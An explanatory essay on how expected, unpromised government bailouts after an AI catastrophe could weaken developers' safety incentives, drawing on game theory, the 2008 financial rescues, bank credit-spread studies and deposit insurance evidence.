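# Unpromised Government Bailouts After an AI Catastrophe

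## Why governments pay after disasters they never promised to cover

After a disaster, governments often spend public money on people and companies that no law or contract required them to help. An unpromised bailout after an AI catastrophe would be this kind of spending after an accident or attack in which an AI system did very great harm. Such bailouts matter well before any catastrophe, because people who expect to be rescued have less reason to avoid risks.

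Suppose attackers use an AI model to break into a country's hospitals and payment networks, causing $500 billion in losses. A court holds the model's maker liable. The maker is a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and it has $100 billion in assets and insurance combined. No law determines who covers the other $400 billion, and the hospitals need money within days. Does the government pay, and was the developer counting on that when it decided how much testing the model needed?

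A backstop is a government commitment to bear losses above some level. An explicit backstop is written into a law or contract before the loss, with stated terms. Under the Price-Anderson Act, for example, the US government originally agreed to indemnify nuclear operators. The hospitals in the example have no explicit backstop, but they may still have an implicit one, which is a widely held expectation that government will pay although no law or contract requires it.

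Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Charity hazard is moral hazard that comes from expecting disaster aid, and it includes going without insurance. A company is judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it can pay for, so liability for the excess does not deter it.

A judgment-proof developer, one that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, has too little reason to invest in safety even if nobody expects a rescue. If the attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the country faces an expected loss of $500 million a year, while the developer and its insurers face only $100 million because they cannot lose more than they have. A safety measure that costs $200 million a year and removes the danger is therefore worth the money to the country but not to the developer. An expected rescue makes the developer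 less careful only if it reduces that $100 million further.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists judgment-proofness and charity hazard as separate distortions, and argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse aid to disaster victims or a critical industry. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a commercial interest in arguing for insurance, but the point about credibility predates the AI industry by decades.

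### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan named the problem in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, which the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. A helper wants to relieve distress but also wants the recipient to make an effort. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's ranking of the four possible outcomes for each side, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. Buchanan's recipient chooses whether to work more or less, which for disasters corresponds to choosing whether to take precautions.

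| | Recipient takes precautions | Recipient skips precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Government helps | Government 4, recipient 3 | Government 3, recipient 4 |
| Government refuses | Government 2, recipient 2 | Government 1, recipient 1 |

When the recipient moves first, it can predict how the government will respond. If the recipient has taken precautions, the government prefers helping (a payoff of 4) to refusing (2). If the recipient has skipped them, the government still prefers helping (3 against 1). The recipient therefore expects help either way and skips the precautions, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The government ends up with its second-best outcome and a bill that precautions would have reduced.

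Moving first does not solve the government's problem. A binding refusal to help anyone would lead the recipient to take precautions, since 2 beats 1, but it would leave the government with 2, which is worse than the 3 it gets by giving in. The government would do better by promising to help only a recipient that takes precautions. The recipient would then get 3 with precautions and 1 without, so it would take them, and the government would get 4. But if the recipient is careless anyway and ends up in real distress, the government prefers 3 to 1 and pays.

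Buchanan called this the active dilemma. In the passive version, the helper does not want to give anything to a recipient who is coping, and pays only because the alternative is to watch a calamity. Sescon compares the helper's position to that of someone paying a ransom. The passive version probably fits AI developers better, since few governments are eager to hand money to a healthy technology company. It has two stable outcomes: either the recipient takes precautions and gets no help, or it takes none and the helper pays. Which one occurs depends heavily on which side commits first.

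According to Sescon, the dilemma arises only where help replaces the recipient's own effort, so the design of aid matters. In Sescon's example, a farmer who works four hours a day keeps doing so if food aid just fills the gap in the family's diet, but cuts back to two if the aid exceeds the gap. If the farmer has spare land, a tractor and training raise the workday to eight hours. After a cyberattack, cash for uninsured losses replaces insurance that a hospital could have bought, whereas engineers who help it rebuild safer systems add to the hospital's own efforts. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, similarly finds that poor households may go without insurance and rely on charity, and that a government can prevent this by giving them the insurance itself.

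### Why nobody believes an announced refusal

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows why a government's advance declaration that it will pay nobody fails. One of its examples is a flood plain. Society would do best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders expect this, so they build the houses, and the government then protects them. Economists call the original plan to withhold protection time-inconsistent because it was best beforehand but is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

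The same paper states the problem in a two-period model. Let x₁ stand for what people do before the disaster, π₂ for the government's policy after it, x₂ for what people do afterwards, and S for social welfare. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that link people's decisions to policy. A government that decides only after the disaster chooses π₂ with x₁ already fixed. The best plan would also take account of this term:

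∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁]

The part before the bracket measures how far people change their precautions because of the policy they expect. The bracket measures what those precautions are worth to society. Deciding late is harmless only if one of the two is zero. With AI the bracket is surely well above zero, since careful testing and secure hospitals are worth a lot, so the argument depends on the empirical question of whether developers, their customers and their lenders respond to the prospect of rescue. As Kydland and Prescott stress, the problem does not come from short-sightedness. A minister may weigh all the future consequences correctly and still pay, because after the disaster nobody can change how careful people were.

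*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes how governments that say they won't cover flood losses end up paying anyway. Television shows rooftops poking out of the water, the public demands action, and officials compensate even the people who ignored the warnings. The next people to build then act on that precedent rather than on what officials said.

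According to Buol and Vaughan, a government's refusal to pay might be believable if it had a binding rule (they suggest a constitutional amendment against flood relief), officials independent enough to withstand the pressure, or a reputation for keeping promises. They also describe a milder rule that would cap relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood. These measures are harder to apply to AI because no government has a record of refusing aid after an AI catastrophe and because, as Buol and Vaughan concede, discretion is most valuable when officials cannot foresee what they will face. A flat refusal would also be harsher after an AI catastrophe than after a flood. If nobody builds on a flood plain, there are no victims to refuse, but a careful AI developer can still have a disaster, and its victims would get nothing.

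Buchanan saw the problem largely as one of character. According to a ProMarket column on his 1975 essay, he wanted helpers to show "strategic courage", accepting the pain of refusing now so that recipients would make an effort later, and thought people had grown too soft to do it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to the original game and finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to refuse. This suggests that a government that cares a great deal about victims would find it especially hard to make a credible threat to refuse help.

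### What voters reward

Governments pay partly out of compassion and partly because of elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, and totaled each over the three years before an election. Their regressions follow each county over time and control for national conditions, disaster damage and the incumbent party's previous vote share.

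In counties where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Healy and Malhotra detected no such gain from preparedness spending, even though each dollar of it prevented, on average, more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. Additional preparedness spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

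The study's most telling result for the AI case is that voters rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments, mostly to individuals. Relief for collective purposes, such as grants to local governments for clearing debris, brought the president's party no measurable gain. This suggests that politicians have a motive to compensate people hurt by an AI attack, but it isn't evidence that voters would reward them for rescuing the company responsible.

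This pattern may not hold for the largest disasters. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered coverage of the bungled first response better than the generous payments that came later. They also note that the government invested heavily in airline security after the September 11 attacks, a kind of prevention that passengers can see. An AI catastrophe would be more like those two events than like a failed harvest, so the estimate of votes per dollar may not apply.

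Past payments also shape what people expect, so an implicit backstop can grow without anyone voting for it. Federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage in the years before the 1988 election to 59 cents in the years before the 2004 election. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise (2011) describe a cycle in which victims expect at least as much as earlier victims received, and elected officials feel they have to give still more to get any credit.

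### Who receives the money

Public money after an AI catastrophe could go to the victims, the responsible firm, or the firm's creditors and insurers. Its effect on the care taken to prevent a catastrophe depends a good deal on who receives it.

In the example of the $500 billion attack, if the government pays the hospitals the $400 billion that the developer cannot, the developer and its insurers still lose $100 billion, so their weak incentive to be careful doesn't change. The hospitals, though, may become less careful and put off backup systems or go without cyber insurance. If the government asks victims to give up their lawsuits in return for the money, the aid also benefits the developer, which then owes less and has less reason to be careful.

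Money for the developer itself affects its incentives more directly. Suppose everyone expects the government to put in $60 billion to keep the company running, because too many other businesses depend on its models. The private loss drops to $40 billion, and the expected cost falls from $100 million a year to $40 million. A safety measure that removes the danger for $50 million a year would have saved the developer money without the expected bailout, but now costs more than it saves.

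Creditors and insurers can discipline a firm before anything goes wrong. A lender that fears losing its money charges a reckless borrower more. An insurer, as Trout describes, can base premiums on each client's own risk, monitor its conduct, make it bear part of every loss, or decline to cover it. Lenders and insurers have less reason to do this if they expect the government to cover their losses. Even if the developer's shareholders lost everything in such a rescue, the company would have had years of cheap credit and insurance while it was taking the risks.

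Rescues also differ in their cause. A catastrophe rescue is public money given to victims or firms because an accident or attack has caused great harm. A financial bailout covers the losses of a firm or its creditors when the firm's business fails or it cannot pay its debts. An AI developer that cannot pay for the computing power it has ordered may ask for a financial bailout even if it has harmed no one but its investors.

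Financial bailouts and catastrophe rescues encourage different risks. Expecting a bailout leads a company to take more risks with borrowed money, while expecting a catastrophe rescue leads it to take more risks with other people's safety. Proof that banks borrowed too much because they expected help is therefore only indirect evidence that an AI developer would test its models less. The two are easy to confuse. Trout discusses both relief for disaster victims and the rescue of critical industries as charity hazard, with the 2008 financial crisis as an example. One event can also lead to both, as when liability for an attack bankrupts a developer that owes money to much of the banking system.

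This reasoning shows the direction of the effects but not their size. It also doesn't show that governments always pay. In 1887 President Grover Cleveland vetoed a bill to help drought-stricken Texans, and after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP paid for damage it had caused. Anyone who claims that expected rescues lead to carelessness has to account for cases like these as well as the bank rescues of 2008.

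## The rescues of the 2008 financial crisis

In 2008 the US government rescued several large financial companies that it had never promised to protect. Lenders had expected such help for years and had charged these companies less interest because of it. Economists can therefore study the price of an implicit backstop before and after the rescues.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against defaults by the homeowners. Congress created both companies, but in 2008 private shareholders owned them. Each security carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee it, and in autumn 2003 Treasury Secretary John Snow twice denied to Congress that even an implicit guarantee existed. Investors did not believe Snow, and according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the view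 that the government would cover the companies' losses was widespread. Officials have since made statements like Snow's about AI companies.

Investors had some grounds for this belief. Each company's charter gave it a $2.25 billion line of credit at the Treasury, which the Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse* treats as the visible basis of the "implied guarantee". (GSE stands for government-sponsored enterprise, the official term for such companies.) The credit lines were far too small to cover the companies' debts, but they showed that the government did not regard the companies as ordinary businesses.

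Government economists estimated that, around 2000, this belief lowered the two companies' borrowing rates by about 0.4 percentage points, saving them about $4 million a year on every $1 billion of debt. The total federal subsidy to the government-sponsored housing lenders, which also include the Federal Home Loan Banks, was about $13.6 billion in 2000. Cheaper borrowing was the largest part of that subsidy.

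By 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the risk of default on more than $5 trillion of mortgages, as Lucas recounts in *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019). House prices were falling, investors doubted that the companies could survive, and in July Congress authorized the Treasury to support them. In September their regulator took control of both, and the Treasury agreed to buy preferred shares in them whenever their debts would otherwise exceed their assets. The commitment eventually had a combined cap of $445 billion, and the companies drew $187 billion of it.

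The holders of the companies' debt gained most from this. Many were foreign governments, so a default would have been a diplomatic problem as well as a financial one. Lucas cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that China held $454 billion of long-term debt from such US agencies in mid-2009.

The government still controls both companies. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent guessed that officials would take up the companies' ownership in the next year or two (Mueller, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, 2026). *How the push to privatization fell apart* (Pascus, 2026) reports that the campaign to return them to private hands had collapsed by November.

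### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns, an investment bank, ran short of cash in March 2008 when its lenders stopped renewing their short-term loans. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, arranged for JPMorgan Chase to buy Bear. The Fed also lent about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want to keep, and Bear's lenders lost nothing.

Six months later Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, faced the same kind of run. Officials looked for a buyer but offered no public money, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities. In return the government took a stake of nearly 80 percent.

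The Federal Reserve's leaders said that they helped the other two firms but not Lehman because Lehman lacked enough collateral for the loan it needed, so the law left them no choice. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues that the central bank did have the authority to lend and that a perceived lack of authority was not the reason for the decision. VoxEU's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, a column on the same research, points to political considerations and to officials' failure to foresee how much damage the bankruptcy would do. It also attributes the decision mainly to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, although the law gave the power to the Federal Reserve.

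Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a reply by colleagues of Ball, questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether officials could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and whether a loan would have limited the crisis.

This disagreement matters for predicting rescues. If collateral decided the outcome, a lender could have worked out in advance which firms would get help. But nobody could have predicted a political decision, which would have depended partly on how much criticism officials had taken for the previous rescue. On Ball's account, the refusal, which lasted one day, looks something like the "strategic courage" that Buchanan wanted from helpers.

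The largest set of rescues of the crisis followed Lehman's failure. In October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion. Within two months the Treasury had paid out $248 billion, including $25 billion each to JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, and over 100 smaller banks also received money. Federal regulators guaranteed newly issued bank debt and widened deposit insurance. Conditions were worsening anyway, so the order of events doesn't prove that Lehman's failure caused each of these decisions, but it very likely influenced officials who had just watched the damage spread.

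According to *Still Too Big to Fail?* (Duffie, 2020), the refusal made bank creditors less sure of future rescues, and the interest they charged never returned to its pre-crisis lows. Yet the same refusal seems to have made officials more willing to rescue.

### What the rescues cost

President Barack Obama said in 2012 that "we got back every dime used to rescue the banks". In cash terms, the rescues as a whole appear to have made a profit. The Treasury paid Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac $187 billion and had collected $245 billion from them by 2014, a profit of $58 billion. ProPublica, a news organization that tracked those two companies and TARP together, put the combined profit at $97 billion by September 2018.

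Lucas rejects this way of counting because it leaves out the risk taxpayers took. Suppose the government gives a failing company $100 in return for a claim that has an 80 percent chance of paying $115 and a 20 percent chance of paying nothing. The claim is worth $92 on average. A private investor would pay less, since the bad outcome would probably come in a deep recession, when losses hurt most. The help therefore costs the public more than $8 on the day the government gives it, even though the accounts will most likely show a $15 profit later.

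Fair-value accounting measures the cost of a bailout as the gap between what the government hands over and the market value of what it gets back. On this basis, Lucas puts the cost of rescuing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at $311 billion. TARP cost $90 billion, compared with a cash loss of about $30 billion. The published version of the analysis, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas 2019), puts the total for all the American rescues at $498 billion, or 3.5 percent of GDP in 2009.

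The estimated cost of a rescue depends heavily on the date of the valuation. In 2006, Lucas and McDonald estimated that future rescues of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would cost about $8 billion over the next ten years. Markets were calm, so a rescue seemed unlikely, and the one that came was far worse than most of the outcomes in their model. The $311 billion estimate reflects the fear in markets in 2009, and anyone who thinks markets were too pessimistic then would choose a lower figure. A government that tried to price an implicit backstop for AI would find it much harder to estimate the odds of a rescue in advance, because it has no past AI catastrophes to draw on.

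Lucas doesn't count a payment as a bailout if the recipients paid a fair premium beforehand, or if the government has a credible way to recover the full value from the industry afterwards. In either case, taxpayers have given nothing away. Lucas thinks recovering the money through later charges, called recoupment, can be the best arrangement when nobody knows how likely or how large the losses are and moral hazard is not an important concern. The likelihood and size of losses from AI are unknown, but moral hazard probably is an important concern.

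### How researchers measure an expected rescue

A credit spread is the extra interest that a borrower pays over a safe rate. Deen and Dimitrov (2026), in *Systemic at Home*, write a large bank's spread as

s = π × p × L

Here p is the probability that the bank defaults in a given year, L is the share of their money that creditors would then lose without help, and π is the probability that no help comes. For a bank with a 2 percent chance of default whose creditors would lose 60 percent, the spread is 120 basis points if nobody expects a rescue (π is 1). If lenders think a rescue is 95 percent likely, the spread falls to 6 basis points. If their confidence slips to 87 percent, the spread rises to about 16 basis points, more than two and a half times as much.

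Researchers can observe the spread, s, but a low spread may mean either that the bank is safe or that lenders expect a rescue. In *End of Market Discipline*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) separated these explanations by using US bonds traded between 1990 and 2012 to test whether riskier institutions paid more to borrow. The spread rose with risk for most financial institutions but not for the largest, which could therefore take bigger risks without paying more for their debt.

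To check that government support explained the pattern, Acharya and colleagues compared bonds of the same firm, some with an explicit guarantee and some with only an implicit one. They also used credit-rating agencies' assessments of government support, which measure rating uplift, the part of a bank's credit rating that comes from expected help instead of its own finances. In a study of 123 US bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013, Forssbæck and Nielsen (2016) found that a higher probability of rescue made spreads respond less to risk. The effect disappeared when they left out the largest banks.

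In testimony to the Senate, Anginer (2014) put the subsidy to large institutions at about $30 billion a year on average from 1990 to 2012, with a peak of more than $150 billion in 2009. Lehman's failure had just shown that the government might not rescue a failing institution, but the risk of default had risen enough to outweigh that doubt, since a guarantee is worth most when default is likely.

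Anginer found no such advantage among the largest companies outside finance. This counts against the idea that a frontier AI developer would get cheap credit merely because it is big. Lenders would have to believe that its failure would cause other businesses to fail, as a large bank's failure can.

Option prices offer another way to separate the two explanations. Shareholders usually lose most of their money even when the government rescues a bank, so the price of an option that pays off when the bank's shares collapse reflects the risk of failure, whether or not creditors get help. A credit default swap, a form of insurance on the bank's debt, pays out only if creditors lose money, so its price reflects both the risk of failure and the chance of rescue. *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2026) compared the two for large US banks. Before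 the crisis, prices implied that creditors expected to lose only about 10 percent of their money in a default. The figure reached roughly 40 percent in 2007–09, stayed near 30 percent for much of the 2010s and was around 20 percent by 2020.

### Whether new rules changed expectations

After the crisis, governments tried to make a refusal to rescue banks believable by making it less destructive. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in the United States and similar European laws gave authorities a process, called resolution, for dealing with a failing bank without a disorderly bankruptcy. The main tool in Europe is the bail-in, in which authorities cancel part of what the bank owes and give the lenders shares in exchange, so that the bank can stay open without public money. Regulators also required banks to fund themselves with more shareholders' money. But the crisis had left the industry more concentrated,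 which may have made the largest banks even harder to let fail.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that the largest US banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the crisis than before it, at the same risk of insolvency. They modeled the value of six banks using the banks' financial statements and the prices of their debt, shares and options. The American Economic Association's summary of the results, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), reports that the chance of rescue fell but still averages about 87 percent.

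| Estimate for large US banks | Chance of rescue before the crisis | Chance of rescue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Duffie, from an earlier version of the same project | 65% | about 20% |
| Berndt and colleagues | about 95% | 80–90% |
| Falasconi | about 94% | 75% after Dodd-Frank, later about 85% |

All three estimates fall, but the first suggests that lenders had largely stopped expecting help, while the other two suggest that they still counted on it. The formula for the spread helps explain how such different levels can fit similar data, because the change in a bank's borrowing cost depends on how many times larger the chance of *no* rescue became. That chance rose from 35 to 80 percent in Duffie's version, a factor of 2.3, and from 5 to about 13 percent in the later one, a factor of 2.6. The rise in borrowing costs is therefore better established than any particular probability. The probabilities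 also come from market prices, which include a reward for bearing risk, so they are not plain forecasts.

Higher spreads could also mean that the banks had become riskier, so Falasconi compares changes in spreads with changes in default risk. If banks had only become weaker, both should have risen. Instead, after 2010 the default risk implied by option prices returned to its old level while spreads stayed high. Average spreads rose by 34 basis points. In Falasconi's model, lower expectations of rescue added 28, weaker bank finances added 18, and stricter capital rules subtracted 12.

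After the crisis, the share of their assets that banks financed with debt fell by about 3 percentage points. By the same model's estimate, roughly half of that fall came from lenders' lower expectations of rescue. This is evidence that moral hazard weakened as rescue seemed less likely, although it depends on the model's account of how banks choose their debt.

In Europe the change is harder to see. Deen and Dimitrov studied credit default swaps on 32 banks in 13 countries from 2008 to 2024, controlling for the banks' capital, loan quality, earnings and other features. Banks with assets worth more than half of their home country's GDP had spreads 31.5 percent lower than comparable smaller banks, a difference of about 35 basis points. From 2014, after the new European rules arrived, the gap was wider, at about 39 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent of GDP, which few banks reach, the gap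 is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

In this study, the advantage depended on a bank's size relative to its home economy, and it shrank when the home government's own credit looked weaker. An official designation as a bank of global importance made no measurable difference. Lenders seem to consider both whether a government would want to pay and whether it could afford to. *Pricing liquidity support* (Isch-Taudien, Monnet and Niepelt) estimates that being too big to fail saved UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, at least $2.9 billion in funding costs in 2022.

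Another large Swiss bank, Credit Suisse, gave the new rules their first major test when it failed in March 2023. The authorities had a plan ready to make its creditors bear losses, but they feared for financial stability and instead arranged a takeover by UBS with public guarantees. Holders of the class of bonds designed to absorb losses first lost their whole investment, but the bail-in creditors next in line lost nothing.

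*The credibility of bail-in* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, follows the bonds of 94 banks in 22 countries over the next year. Spreads on bail-in bonds fell in Switzerland, the euro area and the United Kingdom, while spreads on safer senior bonds barely moved. Investors had apparently changed their view of who would pay for a bank's failure, but not of how likely a failure was. Spreads fell more at weaker banks, and investors reacted less to news about banks' earnings. The rescue undid part of what ten years of preparation had done to make a refusal to bail out banks believable.

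### Lenders were protected, but were managers?

Managers decide how much risk a company takes, and the rescues of 2008 often did little for managers who owned shares in their companies. Duffie and Lucas agree that shareholders of rescued companies generally lost almost everything, while creditors got their money back. James Cayne, the chairman of Bear Stearns, sold a stake once worth about $1 billion for $61 million. No sensible executive would aim for such a result, so it is fair to doubt that the prospect of a rescue made anyone careless.

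Owners benefit from an expected rescue before it happens. A lender who expects a rescue accepts a lower interest rate, and so gains nothing on average until the crisis arrives. Meanwhile, Lucas explains, the company's savings go to shareholders, employees or customers, depending on how much competition it faces. Duffie reports that these savings accounted for about 31 percent of the market value of the largest US banks' shares before the crisis, though this figure comes from the earlier version of the model. According to the Furman Center, managers at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used the advantage to produce extra profits for shareholders and themselves.

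The expectation of a bailout can therefore affect managers even if they aren't planning on one. Cayne's losses are consistent with this, since people can lose a fortune on a risk that looked worthwhile when credit was cheap.

The objection is stronger for AI. A developer that raises most of its money from shareholders saves little from cheaper debt, and those shareholders could still lose everything in a catastrophe. Even for a developer with large debts, an expected bailout would weaken the incentive to test models carefully only if lenders would otherwise charge a careless developer more. Lenders to a bank can judge its risk from the capital ratios and loan losses it publishes every quarter. Lenders to an AI company have no comparable measure of how likely its models are to cause a disaster, so even if they expected no bailout, they may charge a careless developer little more than a careful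 one.

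## Deposit insurance and the 2023 bank failures

Deposit insurance is an explicit promise to repay savers if their bank fails. In many countries it replaced an implicit one. Economists have compared how much risk banks took with and without this explicit promise. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, most of its deposits were uninsured, and the US government protected them anyway.

### How the American scheme works

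Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If depositors suspect that others are about to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, so even a sound bank can fail. Insured depositors have no reason to rush, but they also have no reason to care whether their bank is sound.

Congress introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, during a banking crisis. *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe* (Kane and Demirguc-Kunt, 2001) says its main aim was to restore confidence in banks, and that protecting small savers was secondary. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs the scheme. In 2023 it insured up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, with separate limits for different kinds of account. Banks pay premiums into a fund, which held about $128 billion at the end of 2022. When a bank fails, the FDIC repays insured deposits in full and sells the bank's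 assets. Depositors with money above the limit normally wait for a share of the proceeds, and they can lose part of the excess.

For decades every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance, however much risk it took. In the 1980s many savings and loan associations, which funded home loans with insured deposits, gambled and failed, and their federal insurer became insolvent. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring regulators to act promptly when a bank's capital ran low and by making premiums depend on risk. By 2001 a bank with $1 billion of insured deposits might owe between nothing and $2.7 million a year. An accurate risk-based price could in principle remove the incentive to gamble with insured money, but Kane and Demirguc-Kunt warn that such prices are politically and administratively hard to set.

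An explicit backstop also depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. In 1987, when the savings and loan insurer's insolvency was becoming obvious, riskier associations had to offer higher interest even on fully insured deposits because savers doubted the insurer's guarantee.

### Does explicit insurance make banks riskier?

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and concluded that explicit deposit insurance tends to make banking systems less stable (*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability*, 2000; journal version 2002). Their statistical model estimates how the features of a country's insurance scheme change the odds of a banking crisis in a given year, controlling for growth, inflation, interest rates, income per person and other conditions. The main regressions covered about 900 country-years and 40 crises.

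The effects were large where schemes were generous or government-run. Countries scored 0 if they had no explicit scheme, 1 for a scheme without a standing fund, and 2 for a scheme with one. Each step added 0.454 to the log odds of a crisis, so moving from no scheme to a funded one multiplied the odds by about 2.5. That would turn a 3 percent yearly chance of a crisis into about 7 percent. Government management multiplied the odds by about 2.2. The estimate for privately managed schemes was too imprecise to show either harm or safety.

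The evidence against deposit insurance itself is weaker. When Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache recorded only whether a country had an explicit scheme, the link to crises was significant only at the 10 percent level. Eichengreen and Arteta used that simpler measure and left out developed countries, and the link did not hold up. In countries with strong institutions, such as efficient courts and low corruption, the effect of insurance on crises was not statistically significant.

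European data suggest that explicit insurance can even reduce risk. Gropp and Vesala (2004), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, followed 128 banks in the 15 EU countries from 1992 to 1998. A 1994 European law required every member to guarantee deposits up to at least €20,000. Greece, Portugal, Sweden and Finland, which had no explicit scheme at the time, introduced one over the next few years. Gropp and Vesala measured each bank's debt, its problem loans and how much its share price varied independently of the wider market. Their regressions allowed for permanent differences between countries.

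With explicit insurance, problem loans were lower by about 2.2 percent of assets, a large difference given an average of 2.6 percent. Share-price volatility fell by about 25 percent at banks that were not among the largest in their country. Banks took some advantage of the new protection by borrowing slightly more relative to their value and relying more on insured deposits, but their overall risk still fell.

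Gropp and Vesala explain this with a model in which a bank checks its borrowers more carefully when its own lenders would charge it for being careless. The incentive depends on how much of the bank's funding is exposed to loss:

E = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here a is the share of funding that comes from deposits, d is the chance that the government repays depositors if the bank fails, and b is the chance that it repays other lenders. The table applies the formula to a bank that gets 70 percent of its funding from deposits, close to the average in the study. The values of d and b are illustrative.

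| Arrangement | Chance that depositors get repaid | Chance that other lenders get repaid | Exposed share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit insurance, rescue likely | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| No explicit insurance, rescue unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Explicit insurance, lenders believe the limit | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit insurance, lenders doubt the limit | 100% | 80% | 6% |

Insurance with a believable limit brings the exposed share to 30 percent. That is up from 20 percent if everyone had expected a rescue, so the bank becomes more careful, but down from 80 percent if nobody had expected much help. If lenders think the government will ignore the limit, insurance leaves almost nobody with a reason to watch the bank.

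This could reconcile the two studies. The first included many developing countries, where Gropp and Vesala think weak institutions may have made limits hard to believe. Some of these countries also lacked developed markets for the kinds of bank debt whose holders might monitor risk. The measures of scheme design scored every country without explicit insurance as zero, although savers in some of those countries may have expected a complete rescue. The average effect of adopting insurance therefore covers both countries that narrowed their protection and countries that widened it.

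Neither study measured what lenders believed, but some of the European results fit the explanation. Problem loans fell more at banks with more subordinated debt, which is repaid after deposits when a bank fails. Share-price volatility did not fall at banks with more than 12 percent of their country's banking assets, whose lenders probably expected a rescue regardless of the law. But problem loans did fall at those banks, which fits the explanation less well.

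The European evidence is also limited. The sample has 128 banks, but only 15 are from Greece, Portugal and Sweden, the only countries that introduced insurance during the study period. Sweden was recovering from a banking crisis, so its banks might have become safer anyway. Gropp and Vesala repeated the test with only the four countries that adopted insurance late and found an effect in the same direction, but they had just 56 observations.

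Later research found costs as well as benefits. *Deposit Insurance Adoption and Bank Risk Taking* (2013) found that banks' capital relative to assets fell by around 15 percent after countries adopted insurance, which brought the banks closer to insolvency. Large banks did not respond, much as in the European study. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk* (2013) compared 4,109 banks in 96 countries and found that banks were riskier from 2004 to 2006 where insurance was generous. But during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks were safer in countries with deposit insurance. Insurance seems to encourage risk in good years and prevent panic in bad ones, so a study's results depend partly on which years it covers.

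### New Zealand's one-day guarantee

New Zealand had no deposit insurance when the financial crisis reached it. On Sunday, October 12, 2008, ministers feared that savers would move their money to Australia. The government designed and announced a guarantee that same day, according to the *Auditor-General's overview*. The guarantee covered banks and also finance companies, which took money from ordinary savers and often lent it to property developers.

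Under the terms announced that Sunday, institutions with less than NZ$5 billion of retail deposits could join for free. Larger institutions paid 0.1 percent a year on deposits above that amount. The big banks therefore paid the fee, while the finance companies, which were much more likely to fail, did not. The government soon added charges for rapid growth, which were higher for institutions with weaker credit ratings, but small companies still paid nothing to insure the deposits they already held.

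The guarantee made a risky finance company as secure for savers as a safe bank, so they had an incentive to choose whichever paid more interest. Some finance companies increased their borrowings by almost 1,000 percent under the scheme, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Treasury didn't protect taxpayers*. Treasury officials had recognized from the start that the guarantee might change how these companies behaved. The Auditor-General, Lyn Provost, concluded that the Treasury should have limited the flow of deposits into finance companies (Ruth 2011, *Treasury should have limited finance company deposits*).

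Nine of the 30 finance companies that the government accepted into its guarantee scheme failed, and it paid about NZ$2 billion to more than 42,000 depositors. Of that, NZ$1.58 billion was for South Canterbury Finance, which joined the scheme in November 2008 and collapsed in August 2010. The government expected to recover about NZ$900 million from the failed companies, according to Bond (2011), in *English backs Treasury over guarantee scheme criticism*. That would leave a net cost of about NZ$1.1 billion.

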